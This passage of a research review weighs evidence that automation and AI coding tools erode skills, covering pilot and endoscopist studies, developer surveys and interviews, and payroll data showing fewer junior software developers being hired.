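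The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged how far each pilot was from the ideal path. A pilot who drifts a little but stays within limits would do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Casner and colleagues also noticed some rustiness, but had no comparison group of pilots with plenty of recent practice. Bainbridge had expected something similar, since she thought the refinements of a physical skill, such as timing, were lost first.

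Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, also found that recent hand-flying mattered more than long-term experience, especially for holding the right speed. He opens with an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to land by hand at East Midlands airport in England. They forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director gave no cue to descend. When they noticed, they switched off the flight director and continued on the basic instruments. They still had enough distance to recover safely, but the pilot, out of practice at hand-flying, could not hold the aircraft steady. It lost too much speed and its tail struck the runway.

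Pilots may not notice the decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their flying fell below the US standard for an airline pilot's certificate on all five.

### Endoscopists and AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

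*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. As part of a larger trial, the clinics used the tool on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

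In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the tool. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were somewhat younger and more often male. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. The endoscopists may also have hurried because they had more examinations to do, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

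The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could be partly due to chance, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study had no comparison clinic without the tool. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found unaided before the tool arrived. In randomised trials, AI raised detection by about eight points on average, so either the endoscopists had become worse even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

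It would also be surprising if people with decades of experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off, which concerns attention more than knowledge. In a separate experiment, endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was also monitoring the screen. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may have shifted effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They see this "skill reallocation" as harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was hypothesis-generating.

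Later studies have not found the same drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced endoscopists, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. The remaining gain over their starting point almost vanished when the researchers allowed for differences between individual endoscopists, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

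The Norwegian result does not rule out some loss of skill. Its margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 24% in the experienced group's odds of finding a polyp, compared with an estimated fall of 31% in the odds of finding an adenoma in Poland. The study left out polyps under five millimetres, so it could also have missed a decline in spotting the smallest ones. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Any loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

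A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms, and Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed the results for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomed the result but noted that developers of the AI system were on the study team. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised the concern that AI may distract endoscopists from serious lesions, since the same data showed 31 invasive cancers found in the group without AI and 16 in the equally large group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answered that these cancers were about two centimetres across on average, so AI was unlikely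 to affect whether endoscopists saw them. They attributed the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients.

The Polish result is best read as an early warning. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) likewise rates it as a signal from a single study that could have other explanations. So far, the evidence of lasting skill loss is much weaker in medicine than in aviation.

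### Accountants whose software went away

Accounting is closer to programming, since both are rule-based desk work. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines an IT service firm that stopped using a program that automated accounting and reporting for its fixed assets (long-lived property such as buildings and equipment). The program had seemed to work well. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the accountants had used it for more than a decade, and when the firm stopped using it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This disrupted their daily work and other processes in the firm, and the staff had to find ways to cope while they recovered.

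The skill loss had begun some time earlier, but nobody could see it while the program was running. A company that checks only whether its accounts are correct would have missed it. A software firm that judged its programmers by the code they produce with an agent would miss the same kind of loss.

This study covers a single firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Over more than a decade, some of them may also have joined too late to learn the old methods, which would be never-skilling rather than skill loss. The case shows that an office can lose a skill without noticing, but not how often that happens.

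### What carries over to programming

None of these studies tested programmers, so any lesson for them depends on how similar the work is. Debugging looks most like the skills pilots lost. To find a fault, a programmer has to keep track of what the program should be doing at each step, notice where it departs from that and check one source of information against another. Casner told Inside Science that pilots must build a picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". Most of his pilots could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were. A programmer could likewise remember a language's commands and still struggle to follow a large program through a failure. The Trio experiment also found its widest gap on debugging questions, although it measured new learning rather than the loss of an old skill.

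Programming has little that resembles moving an aircraft's controls. The closest equivalent may be what experienced programmers do without thinking, such as recognising a common pattern in code at a glance. The pilots' ability to scan their instruments also depended on trained perception, and it lasted. If the comparison holds, experts who let agents write their code would still read familiar kinds of code fairly well for years, perhaps more slowly and with more small mistakes. Their reading skill would help them review an agent's work, but their ability to find out why a large system fails would be more at risk.

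Code review resembles colonoscopy in that both involve searching a large amount of ordinary material for a rare defect. Reviewers who expect an automatic checker to flag bugs may search less carefully. If the Polish study's explanation is right, experts could become less careful within months, but the change might be reversible.

Bainbridge's point about the state of the plant applies even more strongly to software, because a program may change every day. A 747 works the same way from one flight to the next, so a pilot's knowledge of the aircraft stays valid even when it is rusty. If agents make most of the changes to a program, maintainers can keep all their general skill and still lose what Naur called the theory of the program. They would have to rebuild it before they could safely repair anything, whereas a programmer who had written the changes would already know most of it.

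In other ways programmers are better off. A pilot with false airspeed readings has to act at once, while programmers can usually spend hours or days on a fault, look things up and ask colleagues. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The exception is an outage in a payment system or a telephone network, where every minute of delay affects customers.

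Programmers also do more than watch, since they tell the agent what to build and, at least in principle, read what it produces. Casner and colleagues thought that pilots who actively followed the automation might keep their mental skills, though they did not test this directly and doubted whether people can stay focused on a system that rarely fails. If following the automation does preserve skill, two programmers who use the same agent for the same number of hours could end up with very different skills, depending on how closely each follows its work.

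These studies also measured people working without the automation. Programmers will rarely have to work without any AI, and an agent can help look for a fault, which a failed autopilot cannot. For most faults, losing unaided skill may therefore matter little. It would matter when the agent is wrong and someone has to notice. The pilots who followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude are closer to this case than the accountants who had to manage without their program.

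Every pilot in Casner's study had learned to fly by hand before relying on automation, and Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold if airlines reduced that early training. Bainbridge had already reported a concern that the first automated systems in industrial plants, which former manual operators supervised, were "riding on their skills", and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Most senior programmers who now direct agents also learned to code by hand, so their performance is a poor guide to how well people who have always worked with agents will do.

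## What developers and students report

Researchers have no before-and-after tests of working programmers, so they have learned about programmers' skill mostly by asking them. Programmers agree fairly well on how their work has changed, but much less on whether the change has made anyone worse at it.

### How the work has changed

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) surveyed programmers between June and September 2026. Respondents rated 26 statements, such as "I use a debugger to step through code line by line", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The analysis covered 48 people who had used AI: 33 software engineers, nine students and six researchers or teachers.

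| Statement, shortened | Average rating without AI | Average rating with AI |
|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
| I enter a state of deep focus | 4.25 | 3.02 |
| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I have control over design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I talk through technical problems with colleagues | 4.00 | 3.06 |
| I lose track of what a piece of code should do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
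| I review other developers' code | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| I learn new programming languages | 3.73 | 3.10 |
| I break a large problem into parts before coding | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |
| I write large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 |

The differences in the first ten rows are probably real, though those for learning languages, breaking down problems and switching tasks are only narrowly statistically significant. The small differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

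Respondents say they fix bugs about as much as before but use a debugger far less. A debugger runs a program one step at a time so that the programmer can see where it goes wrong. Presumably the AI now does much of that tracing, which is also the ability that the pilot studies suggest is most at risk. Mali and colleagues similarly attribute the fall in reading documentation to the AI writing the commands through which programs use a library, so that programmers have less need to learn them.

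Many practitioners say they now spend more of their time on design and on directing agents. In *Coding with AI*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) analysed 57 YouTube videos in which experienced developers discussed their work. The developers described their role as shifting from writing code to writing specifications, reviewing the result and coordinating agents.

The design half of this account fits poorly with the table. Control over design had the highest rating of all 26 statements for work without AI, and its rating fell by more than a point with AI. Both may be true if people spend longer describing what they want while the agent decides many design details they never look at. Mali and colleagues also included no statement about directing agents, so their survey could not have measured an increase in that work.

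Across all the statements, people who had programmed for five years or more rated AI work 0.64 points lower on average, while the 14 people with less experience rated it 0.10 lower. The experienced programmers may be noticing a loss that the others cannot see, since 12 of those 14 had programmed without AI for two years or less. The experienced programmers may also be nostalgic. Expectations clearly affect such ratings. Nine further respondents who had never programmed with AI expected bug-fixing to fall by 1.78 points, whereas the people who used AI reported a fall of 0.10.

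Developers use AI much less for running live systems than for writing code, according to a much larger survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, though fewer than half of respondents answered the main questions about AI. Among those who did, 48% trust AI's output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% trust it for many tasks including important decisions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) adds that 67% use it to generate code in familiar areas and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Critical services most need people who can handle live failures, and most developers apparently still practise that skill without much help from AI.

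### What students say they are missing

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), Yu and Moon interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026, for about 50 minutes each. Eight were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work, and six were engineers with at least six years in industry. Yu and Moon, machine-learning researchers at Seoul National University, recruited them through their own contacts.

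The senior engineers said AI let them do the small tasks they used to hand to juniors. A start-up founder had let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever". He asked what a junior could do better than a 100,000-won subscription to Claude. But he had learned the trade through the same kind of menial work, as a part-time developer who wrote code as told and debugged every day. He also said that who would become the next senior was a serious, unsolved problem.

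An engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work as before and that the only difference was that AI now existed. Yu and Moon suspect that formal training programmes protect juniors in big firms, while start-ups assign work by efficiency alone. That is a guess based on a handful of firms, and employment records are a better source on the overall pattern.

All eight students and graduates said they now got good results without the struggle they remembered. One had seen only good examples and did not know what bad ones looked like. During an internship, another had given a presentation containing AI-written material that she did not understand and had not had time to check.

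One student took two overlapping courses and got the same grade in both. He felt he had learned much more in the machine learning course, where he did the work himself. The deep learning course, in which he relied on AI, "just felt like I got better at using GPT". He had started by doing assignments on his own, but gave up when classmates using ChatGPT got nearly perfect scores and his mistakes hurt his grade on the curve. If his experience is common, telling students to practise without AI will achieve little while their marks depend on beating people who use it. Another student kept trying to avoid shortcuts but often failed for lack of time, and a third found that open-ended projects still required independent thought.

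Yu and Moon overstate the comparison when they call the two courses "nearly controlled conditions", because it relies on one student's memory of two different subjects. None of the juniors had a job, so the evidence about what juniors lose at work comes entirely from senior people, who may not know what their juniors are learning.

### Developers who say they learn more

Working developers in Brazil described AI's effect on learning more favourably. Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, interviewed 13 people at four companies in February 2026, from interns to a quality-assurance lead with 26 years of experience. Several used AI as a tutor that was always available. An engineer with five years of experience said it shortened the learning curve and gave the team more autonomy. A technical lead asked it what a new technology was good for, then decided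 whether to study that technology properly. Another lead felt able to take on responsibilities they had previously been too unsure to accept.

Interns described benefits too. One asked the AI to explain any generated code that looked unfamiliar, and thought that asking it basic questions freed experienced colleagues for other work. Some teams consulted a chatbot during discussions and debated its answers as a group.

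People who gained from AI often worried about it too. The lead who had become more confident also described using AI for everything as "almost an addiction", and the 26-year veteran no longer trusted work done unaided. A test lead said that colleagues shared much less experience over code than they used to. If Naur was right that newcomers learn a program's theory from the people who have it, this could leave them understanding the program less well. An AI can explain what a passage of code does, but a colleague may also remember which customer complaint led to it.

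Surveys suggest that developers mostly use AI alongside older ways of learning. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a smaller poll from early in the year, found that only 1% of respondents used AI alone to learn, while 58% combined it with technical documentation. Experienced developers still went to the documentation first. In Stack Overflow's main survey, 52% were learning new coding skills, 72% named coworkers as a source of specific answers, and 62% viewed AI tools favourably. In Mali and colleagues' survey, respondents with less than five years of experience rated their bug-fixing half a point higher with AI, although there were only 14 of them.

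Some of these developers probably do learn more, since using AI to ask about ideas is roughly what the participants who scored well on the Trio quiz did. But interviews cannot show how many developers work that way on a busy day, and people tend to describe their better habits.

### Complaints online and one engineer's account

Developers sound much gloomier in public arguments. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) studied 1,154 posts collected from Reddit and Hacker News in September 2025. An AI system sorted the posts under 15 headings, and a researcher checked every label. Two headings directly concern skill: people who cannot explain the code they submit, and people whose ability declines because they rely on AI.

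One poster asked colleagues whether they knew what their code did, and refused to approve it when they did not. Another described a freelancer who repaired a designer's AI-built application by deleting more than 90 of its 100 files. A third called the never-skilling problem a "Catch-22" because using AI well takes an experienced engineer, and becoming one takes years of doing the work without it. One developer was cheerful about these problems, expecting to charge a good price for cleaning up other people's code.

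Baltes and colleagues searched only for discussions containing the phrase "AI slop", an insult for low-quality AI output, and dropped one thread because it was about successful use. Their collection shows what critics say, but not how many developers agree. Even these critics discussed skill loss less often than their three most common topics, which were the incentives that produce bad code, the limits of the tools and possible remedies.

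*Stack Underflow* (Malouf, 2026), an essay in The New Atlantis by a software engineer at a large technology company, gives the clearest personal account of deskilling. Malouf pastes much of his work into an AI agent, including technical questions from colleagues, and sometimes types a question into it during a meeting so that he can answer intelligently. After more than a decade of coding, he took a coding test, partly for fun and partly to see whether he could still do it. The problem was simple and he could have taught the solution, but he could not write it. He gave up, dismayed that he could no longer build a tree, a basic way of organising data, in Java.

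Malouf says that his grasp of architecture survived while "the muscles of execution had withered". The pilots in Casner's study showed nearly the opposite pattern, retaining their manual skills better than their cognitive ones. But a coding test measures whether someone can write code unaided, and Malouf did not test whether he could still find a fault in a large system. Many engineers practice for such tests before job interviews, so he might have struggled even if he had never used AI. His essay is good evidence that an experienced engineer can feel this loss, but it doesn't show how common the loss is or how many hours of practice would reverse it.

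### The tasks that developers held back

The strongest sign of dependence came from an experiment that went wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks in early 2025 when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with newer tools. The 57 participants, ten of them from the first experiment, submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and they recorded how long it took.

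Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR did not allow AI.

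This distorts the measurement because the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, METR measures only the eight tasks on which AI saves no time. Unfinished tasks distort the result in a similar way, because an abandoned long task has no completion time to count.

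In METR's raw data, tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI and new developers 4% less, but both margins of error include zero effect. METR believes the true gain is probably larger but considers its data very weak evidence of how large. It also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, reads the episode as proof that developers now rely on AI so heavily that they will not work without it. Some of them will not, but METR did not test whether they could. Anyone would rather spend two hours on a job than 20, and programmers reasonably refused to go back to assembly language. The effect on skill depends on which tasks developers avoid. A job that takes 20 hours by hand is also 20 hours of practice, and a developer who always gives such jobs to an agent will do little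 sustained work alone.

### What people cannot tell about themselves

Developers are poor judges even of how fast they work. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that developers expected AI to save them time before METR's first experiment. According to Bowley, they still believed it was speeding them up while it slowed them down. *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, in surveys by the software company Atlassian. The tools improved over that year, but some people may have spent more time correcting AI output, and others may have forgotten how long the work used to take.

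Learning is harder to judge than speed, because people have to notice what they don't know. Yu and Moon draw on the psychologists Manu Kapur and Robert Bjork, who argue that struggling during practice slows people down but helps them remember and apply what they learn. So smooth early progress can feel like learning even when little of it will last. Yu and Moon also cite an experiment in which novice programmers who struggled, with AI tools available, often thought they had done better than they had. Conversely, a student may feel that a course taught them more just because it was hard, and an engineer who feels rusty might recover in an afternoon.

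People probably report their habits more reliably than their skills. A programmer can say whether they have used a debugger this month, but may not know whether they could still find a difficult fault with one until they try. The reported fall in debugging, reading documentation and talking to colleagues therefore deserves more weight than people's estimates of their own skill. However, Mali and colleagues warn that some respondents may have rated how much they liked an activity instead of how often they did it.

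The people who answer are also atypical. Our World in Data, a statistics site, notes that Stack Overflow's survey is more likely to reach its frequent users, so the results may not represent developers worldwide. Mali and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers from a university mailing list and online forums, where people tend to have strong opinions about AI. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted only people who already used AI, which excluded those who had refused to. METR lost some of the keenest AI users, and Baltes and colleagues collected mostly critical views. These biases differ in direction, and averaging the studies would not remove them.

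## Hiring, employment and enrolment records

Payroll files and job records avoid the biases of surveys, and they are the best evidence on whether fewer people are getting the junior work through which programmers become experts. Employers in the United States have clearly been hiring fewer young developers. It is harder to say how much of the decline is due to AI, and the best-known estimate of AI's effect shrank in 2026.

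### Young developers on the payroll

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. In a January 2026 presentation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% since late 2022. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, still showed a large fall for this age group, a modest fall for slightly older developers and growth among the rest.

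Almost everyone who was in that age band in late 2022 has since grown out of it, so the fall mostly reflects fewer new people coming in. Employers hired fewer young people into AI-exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations across the economy by published ratings of how far language models could do or speed up their tasks, and split the list into fifths. Software development is in the most exposed fifth, along with customer service and accounting. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable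 gap, and total employment kept growing.

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and the gap is smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13% in ADP's records but about 2% in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which could be due to chance. But in the sector covering professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at 23% and 21%. That sector includes most software firms, so the ADP figures are probably a better guide to programmers than to young workers in general.

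### Comparing jobs inside one firm

A raw gap like this could arise because young people in exposed jobs happen to work for firms that ran into trouble. To check, the economists also compared workers within the same firm. Suppose a hospital group employs 40 developers and 60 nursing aides aged 22 to 25. If money is short and it cuts all hiring, it might end up with 36 developers and 54 aides. Both groups have shrunk by 10%, so the comparison shows no relative fall. If it ends up with 30 developers and 54 aides, developers are at 75% of their old number and aides at 90%. Dividing 75 by 90 gives 0.83, a relative fall of 17% for developers.

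Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) made this comparison across all the firms at once, then repeated it for each older age group. If employment of older developers keeps pace with that of older aides, whatever happened to developers at that firm happened only to the young ones. With data to September 2025, they found a 16% relative fall in employment for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and much smaller changes at other ages that could be due to chance.

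That figure shrank in the August 2026 revision, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the way they match job titles to exposure ratings and filled in missing job codes. The fall for the most exposed fifth is now about 7%. Under the first version's stricter rules on which firms to include, it is about 5%, which could easily be chance. The fall for the second most exposed fifth is steadier, at 11% or 12%. They accept that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused, and now lead with the 19% shortfall, which is not adjusted for what happened to individual firms.

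In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that when they compare within firms to remove firm-wide shocks, the fall becomes significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. This makes AI a more believable explanation for the later years. On a standard set of software engineering problems, the best AI systems solved 4.4% in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, so an employer in early 2023 had little reason to think that AI could do a junior developer's job.

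### Firms that adopted AI

An exposure rating describes an occupation, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular employer uses AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked for employers that do, using LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025.

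Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From the start of 2023 it fell at adopters relative to the other firms, by about 9% after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Reduced hiring again accounted for most of the change. Adopters lost fewer juniors than before and promoted slightly more of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that tasks AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, with no similar change for senior ones.

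The fall in junior hiring began in early 2023, when AI tools could not do much junior work, so it is hard to explain simply as AI replacing junior developers. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon, but their data cannot test this directly. If they are right and firms expected too much, junior hiring could recover, although AI agents can now do far more of a junior developer's work. The study also misses firms whose staff use AI without a formal project, so it probably underestimates the effect.

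*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a September 2026 paper from Denmark's central bank, has firmer information on who used AI, because the country's official business survey covers AI use. It compares employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with that firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these adopters had fallen 11% further below trend than at other firms. It was 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below elsewhere. Reduced hiring explained the gap, which came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. That fits the contrast between start-ups and large companies in the South Korean interviews. But the Danish adopters employ too few people to affect national employment much, and adoption explains only about a quarter of the job losses in AI-exposed industries.

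Swedish employers have also cut back mainly by hiring less. ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, reports that for 22- to 25-year-olds at AI-exposed employers, the fall in hiring was about four times as large as the change in departures. Swedish rules protect longer-serving staff first, which makes it easier to leave posts unfilled than to lay people off.

None of these three studies is about programmers alone, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a possible reason why the pattern would include them. They scored jobs on how much they rely on tacit knowledge and on knowledge from textbooks and courses. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in jobs that rely heavily on textbook knowledge, and faster for older workers in jobs that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. If AI mainly replaces textbook knowledge, firms will pay for experience while cutting the jobs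 in which people gain it. Economists have begun to model this problem.

### Programmers' jobs as a whole

US employment of programmers is still growing, but more slowly than before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, used a US government household survey to follow "coders", people in occupations where programming is an important skill. Before ChatGPT, their number grew by almost 5% a year, compared with 1.3% for private employment as a whole. Since then it has grown by about 1% a year.

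Part of this slowdown came from the industries that employ coders. Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had grown or shrunk as it did but coders had stayed the same share of its workforce. Coder employment stayed close to that number until the pandemic, then fell behind it. After adjusting for these industry changes, growth in coder employment is still about three percentage points a year lower than before ChatGPT. So something affected coders in particular, though this method cannot show that it was AI.

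TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, is more optimistic, arguing that higher productivity has made software cheaper and better, increasing demand enough that the number of developers has risen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, treat programming as the best available test of fears about AI and jobs, because AI is further along there than in other professions. Chen and Stratton's results are consistent with both, since they show gains in coding productivity without matching changes in employment.

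These arguments concern the total number of developers, but a profession can grow while taking in fewer beginners if people stay longer or move in from other work. The payroll records roughly fit this pattern, which could continue for decades before retirements exposed the shortage.

### Explanations other than AI

Interest rates are the most popular rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes two recent papers that find hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall during those eight months. Yet the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. After adjusting for this sensitivity, the fall for the most exposed young workers is still 18% relative to the least exposed. The measure of sensitivity comes from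 before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates hurt software firms that depended on cheap investment. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that interest-rate changes affect juniors at AI-adopting firms more strongly. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of the fall. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose to about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had undone the boom by November 2022. The other 17 came later and left relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

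Tax changes may have affected software jobs in particular. Until 2022, American firms could deduct the cost of developing software in the year they paid it. The law then required them to spread the deduction over several years, so a start-up that earned a million dollars and spent it all on developers could owe tax on most of that million. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. If the tax rule were the main reason young workers in exposed jobs had fallen behind, they should have started to catch up after that, but the gap has kept growing. That gap covers all exposed occupations, though, so it could hide a recovery among developers.

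Brynjolfsson and colleagues test the tax and over-hiring explanations by leaving out computer occupations and technology firms, which barely changes their result. They test offshoring, or moving jobs to cheaper countries, by showing that the gap also exists in jobs that people cannot do remotely. These are good reasons to think that something beyond the technology industry's troubles is holding back young workers. They are much weaker evidence about programmers, who work in computer occupations and can do their jobs from anywhere. AI, the tax rule, the end of the boom and offshoring may all have hurt young developers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves attribute the steep fall in young developers' employment to several factors.

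Remote work may also have made juniors less attractive to employers, because it slows learning on the job. The economists Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on the ADP records, the AI link remained and the remote-work link shrank, so the result seems to depend on the data.

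Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and allowing for this cuts the 18% fall to 9%, or to a statistically insignificant 6% in the version that follows firms from 2021. These lower figures are closer to AI's effect if young graduates are struggling for unrelated reasons, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of that effect, and the 18% figure is better.

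AI therefore probably explains some of the fall in junior programming jobs since 2024, and less of the fall before that. A graduate who cannot find a first job misses the training whatever the cause. But jobs lost to high interest rates can return when rates fall, whereas the kinds of jobs lost to AI are likely to become scarcer as the agents improve.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. Research by the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code found that postings for beginner software developers fell by 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay jumped (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*). The four years began just after the hiring boom ended, so some of the fall was a return to normal.

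### Students and public questions

Enrolment responds to the job market with a delay. American colleges awarded more than 100,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2022, over twice as many as ten years earlier. Computing enrolment fell in autumn 2025, more steeply in graduate programmes, which rely heavily on foreign students. Students who started a four-year degree that autumn will graduate in 2029, so for the next few years the country will have plenty of computing graduates and too few entry-level jobs for them. A drop in applications would then be partly a result of weak hiring, so it would not be independent evidence that the profession is shrinking.

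Programmers also used to learn from each other in public on Stack Overflow, where they posted roughly 100,000 questions a month shortly before ChatGPT appeared. By December 2025 that had fallen to a few thousand. The decline had begun years earlier, as the site filled up with answers and its moderators turned away repeated questions, but AI sped it up. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT.

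Fewer questions on Stack Overflow need not mean that programmers know less today, since those who ask an AI instead probably get an answer sooner. But an answer on Stack Overflow stayed there for the next person with the same problem, often with corrections from others, while an answer in a chat window reaches one person. The loss is small for common problems, which older answers and manuals cover. It matters more for an unusual fault in a new version of a database, which perhaps a dozen people in the world have met and none may now describe in public.

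### The few who work on foundational software

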